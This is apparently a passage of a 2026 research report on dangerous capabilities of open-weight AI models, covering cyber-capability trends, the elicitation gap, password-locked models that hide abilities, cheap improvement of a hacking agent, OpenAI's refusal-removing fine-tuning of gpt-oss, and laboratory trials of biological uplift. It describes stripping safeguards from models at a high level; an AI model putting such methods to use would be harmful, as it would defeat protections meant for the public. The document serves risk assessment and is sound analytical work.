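In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The agency added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

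AISI's description of 2024 agrees with independent tests from the time. It said the best models available then "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026). This includes the best closed models, and open models were mostly weaker.

*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish without human help is no longer limited to a small group of closed models. How far open models trailed closed ones by 2026 depends on the test. Costs also differed. At advertised prices, AISI estimates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that a test run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

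## Whether the tests drew out what the models could do

Llama 3.1 405B failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness in Meta's autonomous hacking test. The same model broke into practice machines in 8 of 27 runs with the more flexible software in Heckel's thesis. The targets also differed, so the software may not explain the whole change, but a model's score depends on how much help the testers give it.

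Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is what remains undiscovered:

elicitation gap = best result a determined user could obtain − result in the test

Tests can understate a model's ability because the model refuses, lacks a tool such as a search engine, or has an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The model's full ability is unknown, so researchers can only estimate the gap from later, more thorough attempts on the same model or similar ones. Natural examples of models with known hidden abilities are scarce, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then measured how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning could recover without it. This is a good way to compare elicitation methods, but it can't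 show how much ability tests of real models missed.

### Why the gap matters more for open weights

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% on some test, and its new model scores 35%. Suppose also that better prompts and tools add ten points a year for the next two years. If the model is closed, the developer can repeat the test after a year, see a score of 45% and restrict access. If the developer has published the weights, the model will pass 50% in the second year on computers the developer doesn't control.

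Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommend treating any measurement of dangerous ability as a lower bound. They suggest a safety buffer, so that protections apply before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A developer may need less of a buffer, they say, if it monitors how people use the model and can step in. Nobody can do that for downloaded weights, so an open-weight model needs the larger buffer.

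Of the reasons a test can understate what a model can do, refusals are the easiest to remove. Gopal and colleagues report that uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared within two days of its release. Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, according to the technical safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of the research.

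### What each assessment used

The table lists the help that researchers gave open-weight models in the main tests before 2025. "Not stated" means the published account of the test doesn't make clear what help the models got.

| Test | Refusals removed | Tools and agent software | Fine-tuning for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology hackathon, Llama 2 | Yes, in one of two versions | None; participants could search the web | Yes, on virology papers |
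| Meta's biological and chemical planning trial, Llama 3 | Not stated | Web search, retrieval from scientific papers, running code | None reported |
| Meta's trial with human hackers, Llama 3.1 | Not stated | None; participants could search the web | None reported |
| Meta's autonomous hacking test, Llama 3.1 | Not stated | Command line, in a simple loop | No |
| Meta's phishing simulation, Llama 3 | Yes | None | None reported |
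| Fang and colleagues, Llama 2 and Mixtral | No | Browser, search engine and command line, in a simple agent | No |
| Cybench, Llama 3.1 | No, but it never refused on ethical grounds | Command line, in a simple agent | No |
| Heckel, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 | Only in one smaller model | Interactive command line and exploit toolkit, in an agent | Only in one smaller model |

A capable attacker could have removed a large model's refusals, given it tools and fine-tuned it for the task, but none of these tests combined all three steps.

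Meta's planning trial used good tools, and few attackers in 2024 would have built anything much better than the system described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The main doubt is whether the model's refusals limited what the teams could do.

The hacking tests left more untried. Wan and colleagues at Meta list step-by-step prompts, fine-tuning, document retrieval and agent frameworks among the methods they didn't use in the autonomous test. When they tested whether models could find and exploit flaws in small programs, they gave each model only a plain request, with no worked examples or tools. They point to Google's Naptime system, whose developers had already reported that tools and multi-step prompting significantly improved models' results in finding vulnerabilities.

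### Translating improvements into training compute

It is hard to say how much these omissions matter, because ten points on a coding test and ten points on a biology exam aren't the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and work it out in four steps:

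1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure it again with the improvement, such as a new tool.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would have produced the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

An agent program called LATS lets a model write several solutions to a programming problem, test them and revise them. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on the HumanEval coding test. GPT-4 had used roughly ten times as much training compute, so on this test LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times as much computing for each answer.

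Davidson and colleagues compiled results from other papers on tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data, and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

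A small group could afford those percentages of the training cost. Gopal and colleagues estimate that renting the chips to train Llama 2 70B from scratch would have cost $3 million to $6 million in 2023. One per cent of that is $30,000 to $60,000, and 0.01% is $300 to $600.

The next table multiplies Epoch AI's compute estimates for two Llama models by gains of 5 and 20, then compares the results with the common estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

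| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP (4% of GPT-4's) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (1.9 times GPT-4's) |
| With a gain of 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ (20%) | 1.9 × 10²⁶ (9.5 times) |
| With a gain of 20 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ (81%) | 7.6 × 10²⁶ (38 times) |

Llama 2 would have needed improvements equivalent to a roughly 25-fold increase in training compute just to match GPT-4 without any such improvements. In OpenAI's trial, that version of GPT-4 helped trained biologists a little and students hardly at all. Llama 3.1 was already trained with more compute than GPT-4, and improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase would put it well beyond any model tested for weapons uplift at the time.

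These figures are illustrative, and the ones for Llama 3.1 are probably far too high. An improvement usually helps with some tasks and not others. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions. It had no gain on translation, although it had a translation tool. Extra training compute tends to help with everything, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. None of the gains in the survey was for hacking or weapons.

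Some of the largest gains also came from training models to follow instructions. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had this training before release, so an attacker couldn't get the same gain again. The remaining gains can't simply be multiplied together, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several improvements are applied to the same task.

The measurements also have problems. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Some comparisons used large models that had seen too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful and the improvement look larger. Davidson and colleagues found a gain of about 9 from step-by-step reasoning on several tests with one family of models, but a much smaller one with another. The conversion to compute also assumes that compute predicts ability within one family of models, and it is much less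 reliable for comparing Meta's models with OpenAI's.

The survey does support the weaker conclusion that a test could easily have understated what a model could do if it left out cheap improvements made after training. These improvements often raised performance on the task they targeted as much as a new generation of model would.

### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured such a gain directly on an open-weight model from the period, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for coding. The model worked inside a ready-made hacking agent on InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed ten unsolvable tasks, then kept 54 for practice and 36 for the final test.

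They imagined an attacker with little money and no outside help, who could improve the agent in five ways:

- trying each task several times
- letting the agent take more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks (about 21 of 36) in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, the best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81% (about 29 tasks). The computing cost less than $36.

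Rewriting the instructions worked best. Fine-tuning helped even though the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. Training on them for longer improved its first attempt at the practice tasks but made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from trying again.

Wei and colleagues also checked seven earlier hacking evaluations, including Cybench and the company tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, but none used any of the last three methods.

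A large part of the gain comes from being allowed to fail. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*

for *k* attempts, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. This is a realistic measure for an attacker who is searching a downloaded program for flaws, because a failed attempt costs only computing time and a successful one is easy to recognise. It is much less realistic for an attack on a live system, where failed attempts may lock an account or alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues treat the two situations separately and found that a small budget bought much less when the agent had only one chance.

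The tasks were also easy, and a 40% improvement is a smaller gain when the starting point is low. Llama 3.1 405B solved three of Cybench's 40 harder tasks without guidance, and 40% more would be about four. On the other hand, the study assumes an attacker who makes limited effort. Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded outside knowledge and stronger models, and they note that real attackers could add web browsing or study the agent's failures.

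The study appeared in May 2025, but most of its methods were older. In 2022, researchers had described fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, and by August 2024 they had described automatic redesign of agents. A skilled attacker could therefore have made similar improvements to Qwen2.5 by the end of 2024.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough attempt to draw out what an open-weight model could do came in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers first tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't train a model of this quality from scratch.

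They made one version that almost never refused, without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They trained another on biology questions, letting it use a web browser during training, and a third on 264 hacking challenges. The main closed model they used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level in both areas. The open models, compared only on biology, were DeepSeek R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

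| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
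| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Testing a model with its refusals intact can hide what it is able to do. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the written-answer test because it declined to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically for that weakness.

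OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither made much difference in hacking. The released model never refused on the hacking tests, and in 74% of cases the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The researchers tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker might manage that on a private copy of some software, but could hardly do it against a live target without being noticed.

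The model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Fine-tuning on hacking challenges did little to fix these weaknesses.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open models. Its researchers acknowledge that they underestimated what those other models could do at worst, because they didn't fine-tune them or give them the same tools. The underestimate makes the conclusion about added risk more convincing, since equal treatment would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, but it makes the total risk from open models harder to judge. On SecureBio's tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored within five points of the worst-case gpt-oss without such fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version might have overtaken it.

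### Whether more biology training helps

The main evidence that biology tests missed little of what the models could do is that Gopal and colleagues saw no appreciable gain from the extra virology training they gave Llama 2 for their hackathon. If specialist training adds nothing, Meta lost little by not fine-tuning Llama 3 for its planning trial.

The experiment was very small, though, and 1a3orn's complaint about the missing test still applies. It cost $20, less than 0.001% of the estimated cost of training Llama 2 and far below the typical cost of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey. The model may also have seen many of the papers already, or have been too weak to use them. The result is reasonable evidence that a cheap and simple attempt would have failed in 2023, but not that a serious one would have.

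OpenAI's work also supports the finding. Its researchers had halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's pre-training data. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The researchers suggest that an attacker may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology, though they also say the missing documents might still have raised its scores.

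Both results concern a model's knowledge. Removing refusals and adding a browser help a user get information the model already has or can look up, and these two changes produced most of OpenAI's improvement. Meta's planning trial already included search, so if its biological results fell far short of what the model could do, refusals are the most likely reason. If the teams used a version that didn't refuse, the shortfall was probably modest.

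### How much room the 2024 models had left

OpenAI's small gains in hacking with gpt-oss may not carry over to models from 2024. Its researchers didn't expect dramatic changes, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had much less of this training, so there was probably more to gain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model significantly beyond its advertised abilities, and notes that such untapped abilities in open-weight models are still poorly understood.

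DeepSeek's R1 gives an idea of what a large improvement costs. Converting V3 into R1 took an estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, and at half that speed the training would take about 1.1 million chip-hours. This would cost between $2 million and $3.4 million at the rental prices that Gopal and colleagues quote. That is within the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker, but it leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. A few well-funded laboratories might have worked out the method for themselves by the end of 2024, but a criminal group almost certainly couldn't have.

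Cheaper elicitation methods would probably not have taken the 2024 models past the developers' thresholds for hacking. The best closed models of that year, which researchers had tested with more attempts and better scaffolding, still struggled with beginner-level tasks. Even if better elicitation had brought Llama 3.1 up to their level, it would still have been far below OpenAI's High level. The elicitation gap matters more for smaller-scale harm, such as attacks on poorly maintained computers, where Heckel's results were much more worrying than Meta's.

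The same reasoning works for biology, but less well. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. Llama 2, Mixtral and probably Llama 3.1 were weaker than gpt-oss, so fine-tuning them would probably not produce a model more dangerous than o3. DeepSeek-V3 is the exception, because R1-0528, which descends from it, came close to o3 on SecureBio's tests. V3 therefore had more potential than its own scores suggested, although most of it was out of reach until DeepSeek published R1. The argument also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

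### Evaluation practice after 2024

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models don't describe how the model behaves after someone has altered it.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones, and propose four criteria to correct this. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

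The review doesn't cover models from 2023 and 2024, when developers had even less guidance on how to test for hostile fine-tuning. The developers of Qwen2.5 and V3 published no weapons or cyber results for these models, so there is nothing to compare with what a determined user could have obtained from them.

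## Whether Llama 3.1 could already guide a weapon maker

By the end of 2024, most published assessments had found that language models gave would-be attackers little they couldn't find online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had reached a similar conclusion in January 2024.

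Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed, but Meta had published the third, Llama 3.1 405B, after its own trial found no significant uplift. If Brent and McKelvey are right about Llama, anyone with enough computing power has been able to download a capable guide to making a virus since July 2024.

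### The argument

Brent and McKelvey believe safety assessments underestimate the risk for two reasons. Assessors assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge that a text-based model can't provide. They also rely on benchmarks that overlook how models help both untrained people and those with some skill.

To replace these benchmarks, the two researchers listed "elements of success", the things a person must do to complete a technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They then held conversations with the three models and judged whether the answers gave accurate guidance, using poliovirus as a test case for other viruses. The RAND edition of the paper, published in December 2025, concludes that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

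The argument has three premises:

1. People can put the practical skill that virus work requires into words.
2. The models supplied those words accurately.
3. A motivated user could follow them.

Together, these three premises would show that someone could make a virus with Llama's help. Showing that Llama increased the risk requires a fourth premise, that the same person would have been less likely to succeed without it.

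### Putting practical skill into words

The idea of tacit knowledge in science is most closely associated with Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's post about the RAND paper, summarises Polanyi's view that scientific advances depend on know-how passed on through tradition and practice as well as on explicit methods. Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that matters to a technical project but is hard to put into words.

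On that definition, a skill that someone has managed to explain was never tacit, so examples of explained skills can't settle the dispute. The important question is how much of the necessary skill can't be explained. Brent and McKelvey think the amount is small. They propose breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and checking whether a model can give guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from online sources. His notes show that written instructions alone weren't enough, since he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, but he managed this without a teacher. They claim that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory techniques for handling animal viruses. They also see earlier efforts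 to document how scientists construct pathogens as evidence that text can convey the process.

Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined amateur can acquire practical skill without an apprenticeship, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because people who tried and failed are much less likely to leave a detailed record. Even a chemical procedure with many steps may be a poor guide to virus work, because someone growing cells may wait days to discover that an experiment has failed and may have little indication of why.

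The Virology Capabilities Test provides better support. It is designed around problems that people can't solve by searching the web. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped to write it, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that practical help includes interpreting images and knowing things that experienced colleagues pass on in person. Experts averaged 22% on the test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October version, which Brent and McKelvey used. At least one of their three models could therefore put some kinds of practical knowledge into words better than the average expert.

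The test can't measure hands-on skill, and every question describes the failed experiment in expert terms. A novice would first have to notice what had gone wrong and know which details to mention.

### How accurate the instructions were

Brent is a molecular biologist, and he and McKelvey conducted the conversations themselves. A biologist can tell whether a model's instructions are right, which a novice usually can't. This matters even if they never openly corrected the model, because an expert knows which question to ask next and when to ask again.

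Suppose a procedure has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the user notices half of the errors and gets the model to correct them, the chance rises to about 60%, and if the user notices all of them, it reaches 100%. So an expert could truthfully report that a model gave accurate instructions, even though most novices using the same model would end up with at least one serious mistake.

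Some independent evidence supports the models' accuracy. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that McKelvey co-wrote, found that a language model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. But a computer program graded the answers, and the researchers said its accuracy needed more rigorous study. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times, but by then the leading models were much stronger than Llama 3.1.

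Other evidence suggests that models make errors a novice might miss. Even the models OpenAI tested in 2025 scored below the median scientist at correcting flawed protocols. Writing a standard procedure is easier than working out why one has failed, so a model could do well in Brent and McKelvey's conversations and still be of little use when something went wrong.

The premise is therefore plausible in a limited form, since Llama 3.1 could probably give a knowledgeable person largely correct written instructions on request. The conversations don't show how much of this guidance that person could have found with a search engine. Brent and McKelvey cite documents as proof that people can write these procedures down, and those documents existed before the models did.

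### Novices in a real laboratory

The claim that a user could follow the instructions needs evidence from users, which conversations with a model can't provide. As Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the planning trials of early 2024 couldn't provide it either, because participants didn't have to make anything.

The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers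 (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The researchers treated three as the core sequence of tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

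Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance would produce. Success was also much rarer than a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (27% with models and 12% without).

Nine successes are too few to draw much from the comparison alone. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They decided to do this after seeing the data. The table gives ratios of success with language models to success without them.

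| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all tasks | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The estimates from all tasks are higher because people with language models did better on four of the five, and the statistical model treats the effects on different tasks as related. The estimated probability that language models help at all with a typical task is 85.5%. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling.

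The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start work and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish.

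### Why the models didn't help more

Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with assembling DNA, because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants who used models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but their requests were correct about as often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert would have caught many of these wrong answers, which is the main reason to doubt that a biologist's conversations with a model can predict what a novice would achieve.

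Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that much of what people call tacit knowledge is easier to show than to describe. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. But people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

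The results support Brent and McKelvey's first premise better than their conclusion. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, a skill that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Five people went on to complete the whole core sequence, so practical skill was less of a barrier than many experts had assumed, at least for standard techniques. But these people learned from websites and videos, just as Breivik had, which makes language models look less necessary.

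The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the results into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work on the tasks only during the four-hour sessions, could read online forums but not ask questions there, and had no reason to persist for a year, as a dedicated attacker might. The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not estimates of how often a real attempt would succeed.

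The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design and run it. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis method before they knew who was in which group, so they had little room to shape the main result afterwards.

### A smaller laboratory trial and a computer-based one

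*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. The pilot is closer to the period because it used OpenAI's o1, a closed model from late 2024. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with o1.

| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
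|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one on the first attempt about half the time. The study's text and its table of individual results give different counts of internet-only participants who succeeded at the second attempt, although both give the same total. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and could have hidden a difference between them.

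The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. In an earlier version of the experiment, ChatGPT gave volunteers spoken and visual guidance, and repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. The pilot does not contradict the larger trial.

Novices gained much more from models on computer-based work. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of questions and tasks, mostly in virology and molecular biology. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, so novices with models gave right answers about three and a half times as often. The paper's headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is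 an odds ratio, which compares the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Only ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, switching between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks. Some had experience testing language models, which most novices wouldn't have. But the ten are closer to the layperson many fear than the science students in most trials are, and the models helped them a great deal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, compared with 27.7% for those with models. Nearly 90% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

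The only benchmark without a gain was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the paper describing the underlying method. They suspect that this turned the task from finding information into interpreting it, although some models also refused requests and the participants' instructions were missing a section. If the researchers are right, a model helps a novice much less when the novice already has the right document than when they don't know where to look.

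The results of the study and the Active Site trial are compatible. Both used the leading closed models of mid-2025, and both found that models helped with finding information and getting started. The study counts a correct answer on a screen as success, while the Active Site trial treats it as only a first step. Laboratory results should carry more weight in judging whether a model could help make a weapon, though computer-based results matter for the planning that comes before.

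### From stronger models to Llama 3.1

No laboratory trial is known to have used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-V3, so any conclusion about them must be indirect. The obvious inference is that if the best models of 2025 didn't measurably help novices to complete the core sequence, a weaker model from 2024 wouldn't have done so either. It depends on four assumptions:

- The 2025 models were at least as useful as Llama 3.1 in every way that matters.
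- The trial would have detected any benefit large enough to matter.
- The participants were similar to the people who might misuse an open model.
- The tasks covered the parts of an attack where a model could help.

The assumption about relative ability is fairly safe for Llama 3.1 as Meta released it. Active Site chose its models because they did well on biology benchmarks. Those models could also examine photographs, while Llama 3.1 405B could read only text. Switching off the classifiers also removed one advantage an open model would have had.

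Fine-tuning weakens this assumption somewhat. Nobody had trained the 2025 models specifically to teach laboratory work, but someone could do that with Llama. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of worst-case risk, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models. But when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, both of which the trial largely provided. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 might have been a better teacher than the original, but it is unlikely to have been better than the strongest closed models available a year later.

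The comparison is less certain for DeepSeek's models. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* lists R1's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 38.6%, between 43.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models used in the Active Site trial. R1 reads only text, so it presumably answered only some of the questions, and the scores may not be directly comparable. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which was probably weaker at troubleshooting, but no published score confirms this.

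A much bigger problem is that the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

At the upper end of the interval around the combined estimate, the models of 2025 would have multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 2.35, from 6.6% to about 15.5%, or about nine more successes per hundred people. If Llama 3.1 was no better than those models, its benefit was probably no larger. This rules out the most alarming reading of Brent and McKelvey, in which anyone with Llama and enough motivation could expect to succeed, but Llama could still have provided a benefit that would matter if many people tried.

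The effect on real attacks would be smaller, because the trial skipped other obstacles. If, for illustration, one would-be attacker in 50 could set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, nine extra successes per hundred would become about 0.18 per hundred, or roughly one for every 550 people who tried. The figure would be higher if a model also helped with equipment and materials, which the trial did not test.

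The participants were also not typical novices, since half were studying or had studied a biological subject, although they had little or no practical experience. Those participants could probably follow a scientific protocol without a model's help, so the models might have looked less useful than they would be to a layperson. Or a layperson might gain less, because they would be unable to spot errors. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells.

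The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice, so it provides almost no evidence on whether a technician or graduate student who lacked one particular skill would benefit. Such people are a realistic threat. The biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, included members with graduate degrees in science. Brent and McKelvey's conversations are more relevant to this group because they show what a model can offer someone who knows what to ask. The evidence against uplift from Llama 3.1 is therefore considerably better for novices than for people with more training.

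Finally, the tasks left out choosing an approach, acquiring materials and integrating the steps, although Brent and McKelvey say a model can explain acquisition. Li and colleagues defended their knowledge benchmark on similar grounds. The gains in the computer-based study suggest that models would help more with these stages than with laboratory work. How much Llama 3.1 would have helped is unclear, because Meta's planning trial covered these stages only on paper.

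Llama 3.1's weights are still available, so researchers could run the missing experiment by giving one group of novices an uncensored copy and another only the internet, using Active Site's harmless tasks. If novices succeeded as rarely as in Active Site's trial, the researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A smaller trial could instead recruit technicians and graduate students, who should succeed often enough for a difference to show.

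## The 2025 closed models that developers judged near the biological threshold

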